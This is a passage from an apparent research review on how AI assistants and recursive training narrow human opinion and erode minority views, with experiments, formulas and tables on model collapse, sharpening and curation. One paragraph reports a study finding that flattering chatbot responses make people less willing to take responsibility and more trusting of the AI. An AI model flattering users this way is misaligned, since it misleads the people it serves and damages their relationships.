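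In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how AI suggestions influence what people write. They interviewed 19 people while replaying each person's writing session, and they analysed logs from 1,291 sessions with an opinionated assistant. Writers often read a suggestion before they had finished thinking, then spent their effort judging it and elaborating on it. Topics the assistant raised were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer had accepted directly. This link may partly reflect the writer's influence on the assistant, which continues whatever a person has already typed. But the interviews suggest that the assistant's text also crowds out people's own ideas. For example, a resident who was about to mention her early hospital shift might see a sentence about air pollution, write about that instead,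 and still feel that the letter was entirely hers.

### Judgments that people learn from AI

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides the best evidence on what people think when they aren't looking at AI output. Its experiments had 1,401 participants. In one, 50 people looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was sad or happy on average. Half the sets were sad, but people labeled them "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers labeled sets "sad" 65% of the time.

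A new group of 50 people first judged faces on their own and chose "sad" 50% of the time. They then did 300 more trials, in which they answered, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their initial answers drifted towards the network's bias, reaching 61% "sad" in the last block. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer to each face, so they must have learned the bias and not just copied it. People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no such drift.

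Participants responded to whether an answer was labelled as an AI's as well as to its content. They changed their own answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI and in 11% of disagreements with another person. When Glickman and Sharot presented human answers as an AI's, participants changed theirs in 32% of disagreements.

They also tested why the network exaggerated the bias. When they trained it on correct answers, 53% of which were "sad", it reproduced that share exactly, but when they trained it on random answers with the same split, it chose "sad" every time. A classifier that can't tell two cases apart is right most often if it always gives the more common answer. Opinion data can resemble those random answers, because two residents with the same job and the same commute may disagree about the charge. A system built to predict each resident's single most likely answer could therefore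 turn a 53% majority into unanimity, although a chatbot that samples its answers wouldn't necessarily do this.

In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. One algorithm overestimated by about 25 points, and people who worked with it raised their own estimates by about 2 points from their baseline. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5. Opinions about the city charge can't be scored for accuracy in this way.

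A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, an image generator. White men made up 85% of its pictures of financial managers. Before and after seeing some of these pictures, participants chose which of six people, who differed in race and gender, was most likely to be a financial manager. The white man's share of the choices rose from 32% to 38%. The choices also became less varied. The inverse Simpson index, calculated from the published percentages, fell from the equivalent of 4.8 equally common answers to 4.3. In a control group that saw pictures of fractals, it rose from 5.2 to 5.3.

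### Ideas and stories

In 2024, Doshi and Hauser found that generative AI made individual writers more creative but made their work more alike. The most important contrary result comes from *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024). In this experiment, 844 volunteers ranked some example ideas, then suggested creative uses for everyday objects, such as a tire or a shoe. In the control condition, all the examples came from people who had just done the same task. In the other conditions, the examples included either a few or many ideas from ChatGPT, with or without a label. The experiment ran in chains of 20 people, with seven chains for each combination of object and condition.

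People who saw many AI ideas produced a more diverse set of ideas, but not more creative ones. The effect sizes were 0.26 without labels and 0.31 with them, which means two ideas from the high-exposure condition differed more than two from the control condition about 63% to 66% of the time. Seeing only a few AI ideas had little or no effect.

Much of this difference arose because the control chains converged. The distance between their ideas fell by 0.39 points per step on a 100-point scale, or about 7 points over a chain. In chains shown many AI ideas, it rose only slightly, by 0.14 to 0.18 points per step. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the AI ideas partly reset people's convergence on one another's ideas. AI therefore looks harmful when compared with people thinking alone, but can look helpful when compared with people repeating one another's ideas. Most residents talk to their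 neighbours about local politics, so the chains are the more realistic comparison in that respect.

They are less realistic in another respect. The ideas came from a version of ChatGPT that never learned from the participants, so the chains couldn't influence them as they would in the human-AI loop. The participants were also unusual, with about 40% coming from a newsletter for creative professionals, and everyone was told to be original.

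Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, examined how the effect depends on the way people use AI and on how many of them use it. In the main experiments, 2,250 people proposed hypotheses (for example, about why the stars might be disappearing one by one) or wrote very short stories. Some worked alone. Others edited a model's draft, gave the model a draft to finish, gave it ideas to write up, or wrote their own answer from its ideas. The researchers measured diversity as the average difference in meaning between two answers. As a check on two of the hypothesis tasks, they also had people sort batches of 20 answers into distinct hypotheses:

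| How people produced their answers | Diversity, compared with people working alone | Distinct hypotheses per 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 100% | 7.5 |
| Copying one model | 33% | 1.8 |
| Copying a mixture of models with different personas | 95% | 7.2 |
| Writing their own answer from one model's ideas | 98% | 7.7 |
| Writing their own answer from the mixture's ideas | 105% | 8.5 |

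The figures for copying are based only on the models' answers, since a person who copies adds nothing. The other figures are consistent with Ashkinaze and colleagues' finding that AI ideas don't necessarily narrow what people write. In the main experiments, too, people who wrote from a model's ideas produced more varied work than models that wrote from people's ideas. But copying, which narrowed the results most, also improved quality the most for the least effort, so people have good reason to do it.

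Nguyen and colleagues calculated the effect of adoption by mixing answers from people who used AI with answers from people who didn't. If a share x of people use it, the diversity of the whole group is

$$D(x) = (1-x)^2 D_H + x^2 D_A + 2x(1-x)D_{AH}$$

where D_H is the average difference between two people working alone, D_A the difference between two AI users, and D_AH the difference between one of each. For people who copy one model, the published results imply that D_AH is about the same as D_H. A copied answer therefore differs from a human one as much as two human answers differ from each other, and variety is lost only between pairs of copiers. Diversity would be about 96% of its original level when a quarter of people copy, 83% when half do, 62% when three-quarters do and 33% when everyone does. A survey taken early in the spread of AI could thus find almost no narrowing and give false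 reassurance.

People who choose to use AI might differ from those assigned to use it, so Nguyen and colleagues also let some participants choose. Half of those offered a finished answer took it, and the group's diversity was 84%, very close to the predicted 83%. Two-thirds of those offered only ideas accepted them, and diversity was 105%. Each of these groups had only 50 people, who never saw one another's answers. The formula therefore describes a single round of use in which non-users remain unaffected, whereas in a real city some of them would hear the copied answers from friends.

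### Networks of people and AI

Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, let statements spread between participants. They arranged 25 statements on a five-by-five grid. About half claimed that red meat causes cancer and heart disease, and the rest denied it. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at each position read the neighbouring statements, chose one and rewrote it. Depending on the condition, the participants were all people, all copies of the AI model Grok, or an even mix of the two.

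Gaubert and colleagues scored statements as −1, 0 or 1 and measured polarization as the variance of the scores. It started at about 0.99 and fell to 0.45 in the human network, to an average of 0.36 in the Grok networks, and to 0.20 in the hybrid network. They suggest that AI may help people reach consensus. But in the hybrid network, the statements denying the claim had disappeared, so the fall in polarization also meant losing one side of the debate. That might be an improvement on a medical question, but most opponents of the city charge would not welcome it.

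The ranking is also very uncertain because the researchers ran the human and hybrid conditions only once each. They ran the Grok condition 21 times, and their reported effect size for a change of instructions implies that the final scores had a standard deviation of about 0.3. If networks that include people vary as much, a gap of 0.25 between one human run and one hybrid run could easily be due to chance.

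Participants had to choose the answer the group would most likely agree with, not the one they believed. This encourages convergence with or without AI. When Gaubert and colleagues asked Grok for its own opinion instead, the average final score was 0.57, compared with 0.36 when they asked for the group's.

### What the experiments can detect

Copying, blending, choosing and adding have different effects on variety, but few of these experiments can separate them:

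| Study | What it measures | Kinds of uptake it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | Wording | Copying of text, and choosing between one's own paragraph and the AI's |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Wording and stated opinion | Copying of text; a shift in opinion that could be copying or blending |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Stated opinion | A shift that could be copying or blending |
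| Bhat and colleagues | Topics in essays | Copying of topics, and additions that depend on the AI |
| Glickman and Sharot | Judgments made before seeing the AI's answer | Copying of answers about faces; blending of estimates about dots |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Ideas | Copying, and the balance between copying and adding |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Hypotheses and stories | Copying and adding |
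| Gaubert and colleagues | Guesses about what a group would accept | Choosing, together with changes made in rewriting |

Glickman and Sharot's dot experiment measures blending most directly, because participants used a slider to set how much weight their own estimate and the algorithm's would get in a joint answer. Williams-Ceci and colleagues' second experiment could help separate copying from blending in political opinion. The researchers know each person's starting opinion, so they could check whether most people moved slightly or a few adopted the assistant's position.

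Much less is known about how long these effects last. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested only short-term effects, and Glickman and Sharot leave open whether the biases they induced persist. The most relevant evidence concerns creative work. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues in which people's work remained homogeneous after they stopped receiving AI help. If opinions behave the same way, they could stay narrower after people stop using AI. If opinions return to normal within a week, each conversation with a chatbot would matter much less, though someone who uses one every day might never have time to recover.

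### From stories to political views

The results on stories probably apply more to people's reasons than to their positions. Someone who copies a story from a model takes everything from it, but someone who asks for a letter against the city charge has already chosen a position and needs only the arguments. Röttger and colleagues found larger distortions when the AI started from a bare rating or a few bullet points than when it revised a full paragraph. Kim and colleagues found that models tend to give the same main arguments when they receive the same question, so a thousand residents could send the council letters on both sides that contain only a handful of reasons in total.

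Positions may also be harder to move than the experiments suggest, because researchers often choose topics on which people lack firm views. Jakesch and colleagues avoided subjects on which views might be entrenched, and Gaubert and colleagues avoided highly divisive ones. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) describes an experiment with liberal, conservative and neutral chatbots in which the opinion task covered lesser-known issues. In the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. Firm views can still shift, however. According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues found shifts on every topic they tested, including the death penalty.

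Moral judgments about one's own life may follow a different pattern, because the chatbot usually gets only one side of the story. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in which Cheng and colleagues found that flattering AI responses can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and more trusting of the AI. Two flatmates who each describe the same quarrel to such a chatbot may both become surer that they were right. They would still hold different opinions, but neither would be likely to learn from the other.

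## Which causes of tail loss remain when people are in the loop

A cause that reliably destroys tails when each model trains only on the previous model's output may do much less when people stand between one model and the next, since the people in those experiments had their own opinions, jobs and neighbours. The possible causes are the three errors that Shumailov and colleagues named (small samples, models too simple for the data and imperfect training), plus sharpening and selection. The outcome also depends on whether lost views can return.

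### Sampling depends on draws, not people

Suppose 1,000 residents all take their view of the city charge from a chatbot that gives each view as often as people hold it, and 1% of people want to close the centre to cars. If every resident gets a separate answer, the chance that nobody hears that proposal is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If the residents share 20 answers, perhaps because a few users post theirs publicly, the chance is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, however many residents share them.

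A population's effective size is the number of independent random copiers among whom chance would change the mix of traits equally fast. Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, show mathematically that if everyone learns from R role models, the effective size is R, however large the population. A single generation with few people also lowers the effective size long afterwards. In one of their examples, a population of 1,000 shrank to 10 people ten generations ago and then recovered, and its effective size is still only about 92.

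Drift is this fast only if everyone gives up their own view in each round. If a quarter of the 1,000 residents adopt one of the 20 shared answers in each round and the others keep their views, the effective size is about 280 and drift is about 14 times slower. If none of the 20 answers in a round proposes closing the centre, support for closing it falls from 1% to 0.75% in that round, rather than to zero.

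Nobody has counted how many independent draws a real population gets from its chatbots, but research on AI judges gives a rough idea of how quickly answers become redundant. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.391, which makes nine models worth 2.2 votes and limits a panel of any size to about 2.6. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), 16 judges from five model families were worth 4.7. Asking the same model again adds even less: according to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from one model are worth between one and two.

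Those figures come from tasks with right answers. The formula also measures how precisely a group reveals an average, so it can greatly understate how well a few hundred independent people preserve rare views. If 1,000 residents share 20 answers in groups of 50, the formula gives an effective number of 20 independent people. It gives the same number if 222 residents repeat a single answer and the other 778 answer independently. But the chance of missing a view held by 1% of people is 82% in the first case and about 0.04% in the second.

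### Capacity and fitting

In Kim and colleagues' study, large models together recovered most of the human arguments that appeared only once, so rarity alone doesn't keep a view out of these models. Tail loss also doesn't require a weak model, because *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) derives collapse from sampling error alone when all the data are synthetic.

The main argument that model size still matters comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. In their simplest case, a linear model with plenty of data, the error on real data is approximately

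$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2$$

where σ² is the noise in the data, d the number of features, n the number of training examples, p the synthetic share and c² the mismatch between synthetic and real data. More data shrink the first term but not the second, so error stops falling at p²c². The word "strong" in the title refers to the existence of this floor, which can be very low. If 1% of the data are synthetic, the floor is 0.01% of c². If half are, it is 25%.

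Dohmatob and colleagues find that poor synthetic data can harm larger models more than smaller ones, although extra size may reduce the harm once a model has more parameters than training examples. Their language experiments used models of 124 to 204 million parameters and simple children's stories, so they are weak evidence about current chatbots. Their theory also assumes that the synthetic data are wrong in a consistent direction, so the result concerns bias more than missing tails. It still applies to the loop in one respect, because if AI-assisted posts misstate what residents think, collecting more posts with the same share of AI assistance won't correct the error.

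Preference training usually gives each answer to a prompt a single score, a limit of capacity that doesn't shrink as models grow. If nine in ten raters prefer an answer that supports the charge, the score can reflect those odds, but it can't show that the tenth rater drives a van for a living and would choose differently every time.

### Sharpening

Training towards such a score can exaggerate the majority view in a model that began as a perfect copy of opinion. Suppose 90% of the city now supports the charge and 10% opposes it, the model has learned these shares exactly, and each rater picks the answer that matches their own view. In the Bradley–Terry model, the standard account of such choices, the odds of picking one answer over another are e to the power of the difference between their scores. Odds of 9:1 therefore mean that support scores ln 9 higher than opposition. If β, which sets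 the penalty for departing from the starting probabilities, is 1, preference training multiplies the model's odds of expressing support by nine, from 9:1 to 81:1. Support then makes up 98.8% of its answers and opposition 1.2%.

The result is the same as squaring both shares and rescaling them to add up to 100%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 has the same effect, and Deffner and colleagues use this rule, with an adjustable exponent, to model people who conform to the majority.

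Now let residents give the model's answer a weight of 0.3 in each round, so that a resident's chance of opposing the charge moves 30% of the way to the model's. (On average, the shares change in the same way if three in ten residents copy the answer outright.) The developer trains the next model on what they say afterwards, and that model squares the new shares. After one round, opposition is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 1.2%, or 7.4%. What happens next depends on whether residents start from their latest view or stay anchored to their original one:

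| Round | Opposition if people blend from their latest view | Opposition if people stay anchored |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 7.2% |
| 5 | 1.9% | 7.2% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 7.2% |

A study that stopped after the first round would find no difference between a city that goes on to lose its minority and one that keeps nearly three-quarters of it. A lower weight slows the decline but doesn't stop it. At a weight of 0.05, blending still reduces opposition to 6.3% after ten rounds.

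Being large doesn't protect a minority either. If residents blend with a weight of 0.3, a camp that starts at 49% falls to 37% after ten rounds and below 4% after twenty.

### People's choices as a filter

People also filter what later models learn by choosing among outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models this process, using image generators as its example. Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, the user picks one to enlarge, and the enlarged pictures end up in a dataset. In the paper's model, the user's chance of picking an output with reward r is proportional to e^r, and the next generator trains only on the picks. When there are many candidates, an output's share changes like that of a view that residents pass on at a relative rate of e^r. Ferbach and colleagues prove that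 only the outputs with the highest reward survive in the long run, in their original proportions to one another. They also show that t rounds of choosing are equivalent to one course of preference training with β = 1/t. Twenty rounds of choosing could therefore shift a model as much as training with the β of 0.05 that raised the all-day charge from 60% to 92% of a model's answers.

They tested this on a generator of small pictures in ten classes, keeping 2,500 of 50,000 pictures per round. When a classifier rewarded pictures for looking like aeroplanes, nearly all the pictures were of aeroplanes within ten rounds. A second test, more relevant to opinion, rewarded pictures for the classifier's confidence in its label, whatever the label was, and the classes' shares still became steadily more unequal. If residents pass on whichever answer sounds most confident, a tentatively worded compromise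 could similarly become rarer even though nobody objects to it.

The theorem assumes that everyone shares one fixed taste, which poorly describes a city arguing about a charge. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models two groups with different tastes that take random turns choosing. If each group rewards only its own view, both views survive in proportion to how often each group chooses. Overlapping tastes weaken this protection. When the two groups' tastes mirror each other, the paper's equations imply that a group with 10% of the turns keeps its view alive only if its members would pass on the majority's view less than one-ninth as readily as their own. Drivers who oppose the charge but often share a well-written defence of it might not meet this condition.

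Their own experiment is discouraging for minorities. When a group had 10%, 20% or 30% of the turns, the variety of classes, measured as entropy, ended between 0.01 and 0.11. Classes mixed in proportion to the turns would have scored between 0.33 and 0.61, so almost every picture must have come from one class. Much variety survived only when the group had 40% or 50% of the turns. Five groups with equal turns kept even more variety, so diverse tastes do help, but the evidence for this is weakest for a group the size of the city's 10%.

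Developers select as well. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models a developer who filters outputs for training and a public that then decides which ones to share. If they share some favourites, only those survive. A developer who likes balance and a public that likes vivid writing would end up with answers that are both balanced and vivid, and a driver's vivid but one-sided complaint would disappear. If they share no favourites, the developer's taste sets the range and the public chooses within it. That last result depends on how the model arranges the steps. If the two filters compounded, the content with the highest combined score would win, regardless of which filter came first. The paper also proves that when tastes differ, no process of this kind can at once preserve what each side alone prefers, give both equal influence and reach the same outcome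 from every starting point.

More human curation doesn't always give a model's users more of what they like. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that train partly on each other's output. In one experiment, users of the first image generator preferred warm colours and users of the second preferred cool ones. The researchers added 2,000 chosen pictures to the 8,000 that the first generator trained on in each round. The added pictures brought it closer to its users' taste when at most 30% of its synthetic pictures came from the second generator, but took it further away when the share was higher, because more of the added pictures were then cool-coloured.

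Zhang and colleagues also argue that feedback between models can reverse the effect even when the chosen data push in the right direction. Their worked example is flawed because, with the numbers they use, departures from the supposed stable point grow by up to 64% each time around the loop, so the two models never settle there. The argument still holds, because other numbers produce the same reversal in a pair that does settle. However, they measure how well each model suits its users, not variety, and a chatbot that fails to converge on its users' favourite answer may be better for minority views than one that succeeds.

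*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users who gradually come to prefer whatever the generator already produces. Without real data, an initial preference for aeroplanes raised their share of the output from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and an initial preference for cats made cats dominate instead. Selection with a fixed taste would probably have produced much the same result, since preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output per round.

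When 90% of each training set was real, the classes stayed almost equal whichever one users had preferred. Wei and colleagues prove that enough real data always leads to a single outcome, but the amount their proof requires is conservative. At their experiment's settings, synthetic data would have to make up less than one part in ten billion of the training set.

Their equations contain a simpler safeguard. If half of the training data always comes from a fixed real source in which a view has a 10% share, selection can't push the view below 5%. In one of their runs with half real data, four classes that each made up 10% of the real pictures had shares of 5.9% to 7.7% after 20 rounds. But if the real half consists of new posts by residents who blend, the minimum falls along with their opposition to the charge.

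### Whether a lost view can return

Sharpening and selection multiply a view's share by some factor, so they can make it tiny but never zero. Sampling can remove it entirely. In the blending example, opposition falls to 0.3% after ten rounds, and a set of 20 shared answers would then have a 94% chance of leaving it out. If that happened, a line of models that trains only on its own output would lose the view permanently.

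People can rediscover a view through their own experience. Suppose that in each round, a net 0.3% of residents come to oppose the charge because of something that happened to them, such as a delivery that cost more than it earned. With a sharpening model and a blending weight of 0.3, opposition then settles at about 1% instead of vanishing. To keep it at 10%, a net 2.6% or so of residents would have to come to oppose the charge each round. A low rate of rediscovery can therefore keep a view from disappearing while leaving it much rarer than it would otherwise have been.

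The same balance appears in the theory of drift. *Cultural Transmission on the Taskscape* gives the formula that Kimura and Crow developed for genes, in which diversity settles at

$$\theta = 2N_e\mu$$

where N_e is the effective population size and μ the chance that an act of copying produces something new. If 1,000 residents learn from 20 shared answers, this measure of diversity is a fiftieth of what it would be if they learned from one another at random, even if they are just as inventive.

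New views also need a group in which they can survive. In simulations by Deffner and colleagues, strong conformity quickly eliminated innovations, even when they were frequent. Networks of close-knit clusters kept rare variants that chance would otherwise have removed, and their effective population size exceeded the number of people in them. Networks centered on a few very well-connected individuals had the opposite effect. A chatbot that answers the whole city resembles one of those individuals, while a drivers' association or a congregation resembles a cluster. Clusters can be useful even if they are small and have little contact with outsiders, since a little migration between two populations restored most of the variety that more migration would have.

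An archive can also bring back a view that nobody holds any more. If a developer includes the old consultation report in the training data, the model can produce the drivers' objections again, though it may still rarely include them in its answers if it overrepresents common views.

A view that reappears may also rest on different reasons from the one that disappeared. A driver who arrives at "never" because of his own costs brings back the position without the church's argument about its congregation.

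With people in the loop, the causes compare as follows:

| Cause of tail loss | Status | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Weakened | Strong only if many people share a few answers and give up their own views |
| Models too simple for the data | Largely absent in large models | Survives where one score stands for raters who disagree |
| Imperfect training | Weakened | Mainly adds bias; its effect on rare views in very large models is unknown |
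| Sharpening | Surviving | Removes minorities if people blend from their latest view; causes a limited loss if they stay anchored |
| Selection | Surviving | Narrows most when tastes are alike; differing tastes protect large groups better than small ones |
| Permanence of loss | Weakened | Absent for views that people can reach from their own experience; survives for those that need a lost text or community |

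## Keeping or replacing independent human sources

An archive can restore a lost view only if developers continue to train models on it. Many of the most alarming results about model collapse come from experiments that discard the archive and train each model only on its predecessor's output. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this method, called replacement, with accumulation, which trains each model on the original data and all earlier models' output. Error grew without limit under replacement but stayed bounded under accumulation.

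### Why accumulation limits error

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved this for linear models, which predict an outcome from a weighted sum of features. A developer might use one to predict the charge a resident would accept from her income and the length of her commute. The first model fits real answers. Each later one fits answers that earlier models made up, with random noise added. If σ² is the variance of the noise, d the number of features and T the number of examples per generation, the expected error of the nth model is

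$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}$$

Under replacement, every generation adds a new error as large as the first. Under accumulation, the ith batch makes up only 1/i of the training data, so its noise moves the model 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum of these terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Here is the error relative to that of the first model:

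| Generation | Replacement | Growing dataset, all synthetic | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

In the middle column, each dataset is as large as under accumulation but contains only the latest model's output. Error grows much more slowly than under ordinary replacement but still without limit, so keeping the original data matters as well as the amount of data. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) reports a similar test on medical records. Raising the number of synthetic records per generation from 5,000 to as many as 25,000 gave minimal protection when no real records were included.

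Accumulation also protects rare views from drift. If a model's 100 posts about the city centre replace the previous 100, the chance that two randomly chosen posts express different views falls by an average of 1% per generation, until every post agrees. If the new posts join the old ones and each model copies the proportions of the whole pool, that chance falls by less than 0.7% however many generations pass. The one post that proposed closing the centre stays in the pool, although the share of posts with its view can shrink. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues proved a similar limit for bell curves in *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024). With 100 samples per generation, a curve permanently keeps an average of 98% of its variance, and with ten samples it keeps 84%.

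### What can still disappear

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model started from scratch and wrote a new collection as large as the original. When the new stories replaced the old ones, error on stories like the originals rose, and an eighth-generation model produced phrases like "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the researchers kept all the stories, error stayed level or fell slightly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original collection, so the experiment shows that accumulation preserves what was in the starting data even when people didn't write it.

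Their experiment with pictures of faces is less reassuring about rare features. When generated images replaced the original photographs in the training data, the image generator eventually produced what was essentially one face. When generated images were added to the original photographs, the faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. A chatbot could similarly keep the right balance of supporters and opponents of the charge but stop mentioning the church whose congregation drives in from the suburbs.

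Developers may also be unable to afford training on a pool that keeps growing. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tried training each model on a fixed-size random sample of the pool. Error rose faster than with the whole pool but more slowly than under replacement, and it usually levelled off. But sampling brings back some of the risk of losing rare views. After 50 generations of 100 posts, each original post has only a 2% chance of appearing in a training set of 100, so the survival of its view depends mostly on copies.

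Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove that when data accumulates across generations, models can stay accurate even as the share of real data approaches zero. The result holds if each generation adds enough samples and the models meet certain conditions, such as probabilities that vary smoothly with the models' parameters. They expect neural networks to meet most of these conditions at least approximately. But they also construct models that violate the conditions, including one case in which the first generation is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of being badly wrong, even though half of its training data is real.

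Even when accumulation works, it can't supply new information. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows that it can't improve a model over successive rounds, and He, Xu and Cheng (2025) explain why in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*. All the synthetic data ultimately derive from the first batch of real data, so they can't contain more information than that batch did. If the council announces a new tunnel next week, no number of old posts will show what residents think of it.

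### One outside data point per generation

In theory, a tiny amount of fresh data is enough to prevent total collapse. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, established this for exponential families, a class of distributions that includes coin tosses, bell curves and Poisson counts. *Physical Review Letters* published the work in May 2026. In an exponential family, the probability of an outcome s is

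$$f(s\mid\theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\exp\Big(\sum_a \theta_a\,\phi_a(s)\Big)$$

where each φ is a feature of the outcome, θ is the weight on that feature, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The usual way to fit such a model, maximum likelihood, chooses the weights that make the training data most probable. This makes the model's average for each feature match the average in the data. When a model trains only on its own samples, these averages wander at random until they reach a state with no variation left, and then they stay there. For posts that either support or oppose the charge, this is ordinary neutral drift.

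One outside observation per generation can remove these dead ends. A model that has come to support the charge every time will eventually receive a post that opposes it. Jangjoo and colleagues show that the averages then fluctuate within a stable pattern, even if the model supplies vastly more data than the outside source. Fitting the model with a prior can sometimes have the same effect, but it pulls the model towards the prior.

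Avoiding total collapse is a weak guarantee for a minority, however. Suppose 10% of outside posts oppose the charge. The formula in *Lost in Retraining* then implies that, in the long run, the model's share of opposing answers follows a beta distribution with parameters 0.2m and 1.8m, where m is the number of outside posts per generation:

| Outside posts per generation | Average variety, compared with outside opinion | Share of generations in which opposition is below 1% |
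|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 46% |
| 5 | 91% | 9% |
| 10 | 95% | 1.5% |

Variety here is the chance that two answers disagree. With one outside post per generation, opposition still averages 10%, but it alternates between long periods near zero and periods well above 10%. Ten outside posts per generation are enough to keep opposition fairly steady, whether the model writes a thousand posts or a million. If it writes a million, though, collapse would take on the order of a million generations even without outside posts, so adding them would make little practical difference.

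The result also requires the model to produce each view as often as it appears in the training data. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proves that with low-temperature sampling, which favors the likeliest outputs, one output comes to dominate from almost any starting point, even if a limited amount of outside data arrives in each round. For example, if one post in 1,000 comes from outside and the model squares each view's share and rescales the shares to total 100%, opposition settles at about 0.01%.

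King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism* presents the finding as a step towards protecting systems such as ChatGPT. Jangjoo and colleagues are more careful, noting that large neural networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes and operate in a very different regime. Their work helps explain why outside data matter so much, but it is a poor guide to how much a chatbot needs.

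He and colleagues analyse a case with more real data, where each round brings a batch of real data and an equal amount of output from the previous model. The best weight for the real data is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. For estimating an average, this weighting reduces the squared error by 38% compared with using the new batch alone, because the model's output preserves information from earlier batches. The calculation assumes that the truth stays the same and that developers can tell which data are real.

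### People can't accumulate their opinions

Developers can keep old text indefinitely, but residents' current opinions replace their earlier ones. If a resident switches from opposing the charge to supporting it, her old posts stay online, but the next survey counts her as a supporter. This happens even if the developer never deletes any data. Ratings are an intermediate case because developers can store old ones, but those apply to old models' answers, so people still have to rate the answers of a new model.

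An archive may therefore preserve a minority view much better than the city does. In the earlier example of sharpening, 10% of residents initially opposed the charge, everyone moved 30% of the way towards the model's answers in each round, and the developer trained on the latest posts. Changing only the training data or the sharpening gives these results after ten rounds:

| How the developer trains the model | Opposition in the training data | Opposition among residents |
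|---|---|---|
| Latest posts only | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Posts from every round | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Only posts from before the chatbot | 10% | 1.5% |
| Only posts from before the chatbot, without sharpening | 10% | 10% |

Keeping every post leaves ten times as much opposition in the training data, but it barely helps the residents because the model reproduces so little of what the archive contains. The minority view survives only if the developer also stops the sharpening.

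### Old knowledge in a changing world

Retained data can also become outdated. To measure this, Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and trained OPT-125m on sentences about where they lived. Between generations, each person moved with a fixed probability. Depending on the run, each new generation started from either OPT's original weights or the previous generation's weights. The table gives the share of people whose current city the models named correctly, with the share of outdated answers in brackets. In the first two columns of results, 30% of the training text stated the current facts and the previous model wrote the rest.

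| People who move each generation | Restarted weights | Weights carried forward | Entirely fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% (0%) | 65% (0%) | 55% |
| 10% | 18% (3%) | 50% (8%) | 53% |
| 40% | 12% (8%) | 28% (21%) | 53% |

When nobody moved, carrying the weights forward helped greatly because each generation added to what the last one had learned. It still worked better than restarting even when 40% of people moved, but at that rate the models gave outdated answers for one person in five. Models trained on entirely fresh text never gave outdated answers for more than 3% of people.

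Le also gives a formula for the share of facts that a line of models ends up knowing:

$$q^* = \frac{\phi}{1-(1-\phi)\,\sigma\,(1-u)}$$

Here φ is the chance that fresh data supply a fact, σ the chance that copying preserves it, and u the chance that the fact changes. If φ is 0.3 and copying is perfect, the models eventually have every fact right if no facts change, but only 81% when a tenth of them change each generation and 52% when 40% do. For restarted models, the formula predicted accuracy on moderately common facts to within 2.3 percentage points on average. It fitted poorly for models that carried their weights forward.

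Newer text can differ from older text without making it false. When Le gradually replaced the passages that models learned from with later ones, the models missed new words but rarely gave outdated information. Old opinions can stay valid or go out of date. An old argument about air pollution may still be sound, but the complaint that nurses start work before the first bus is out of date once the council adds an earlier bus.

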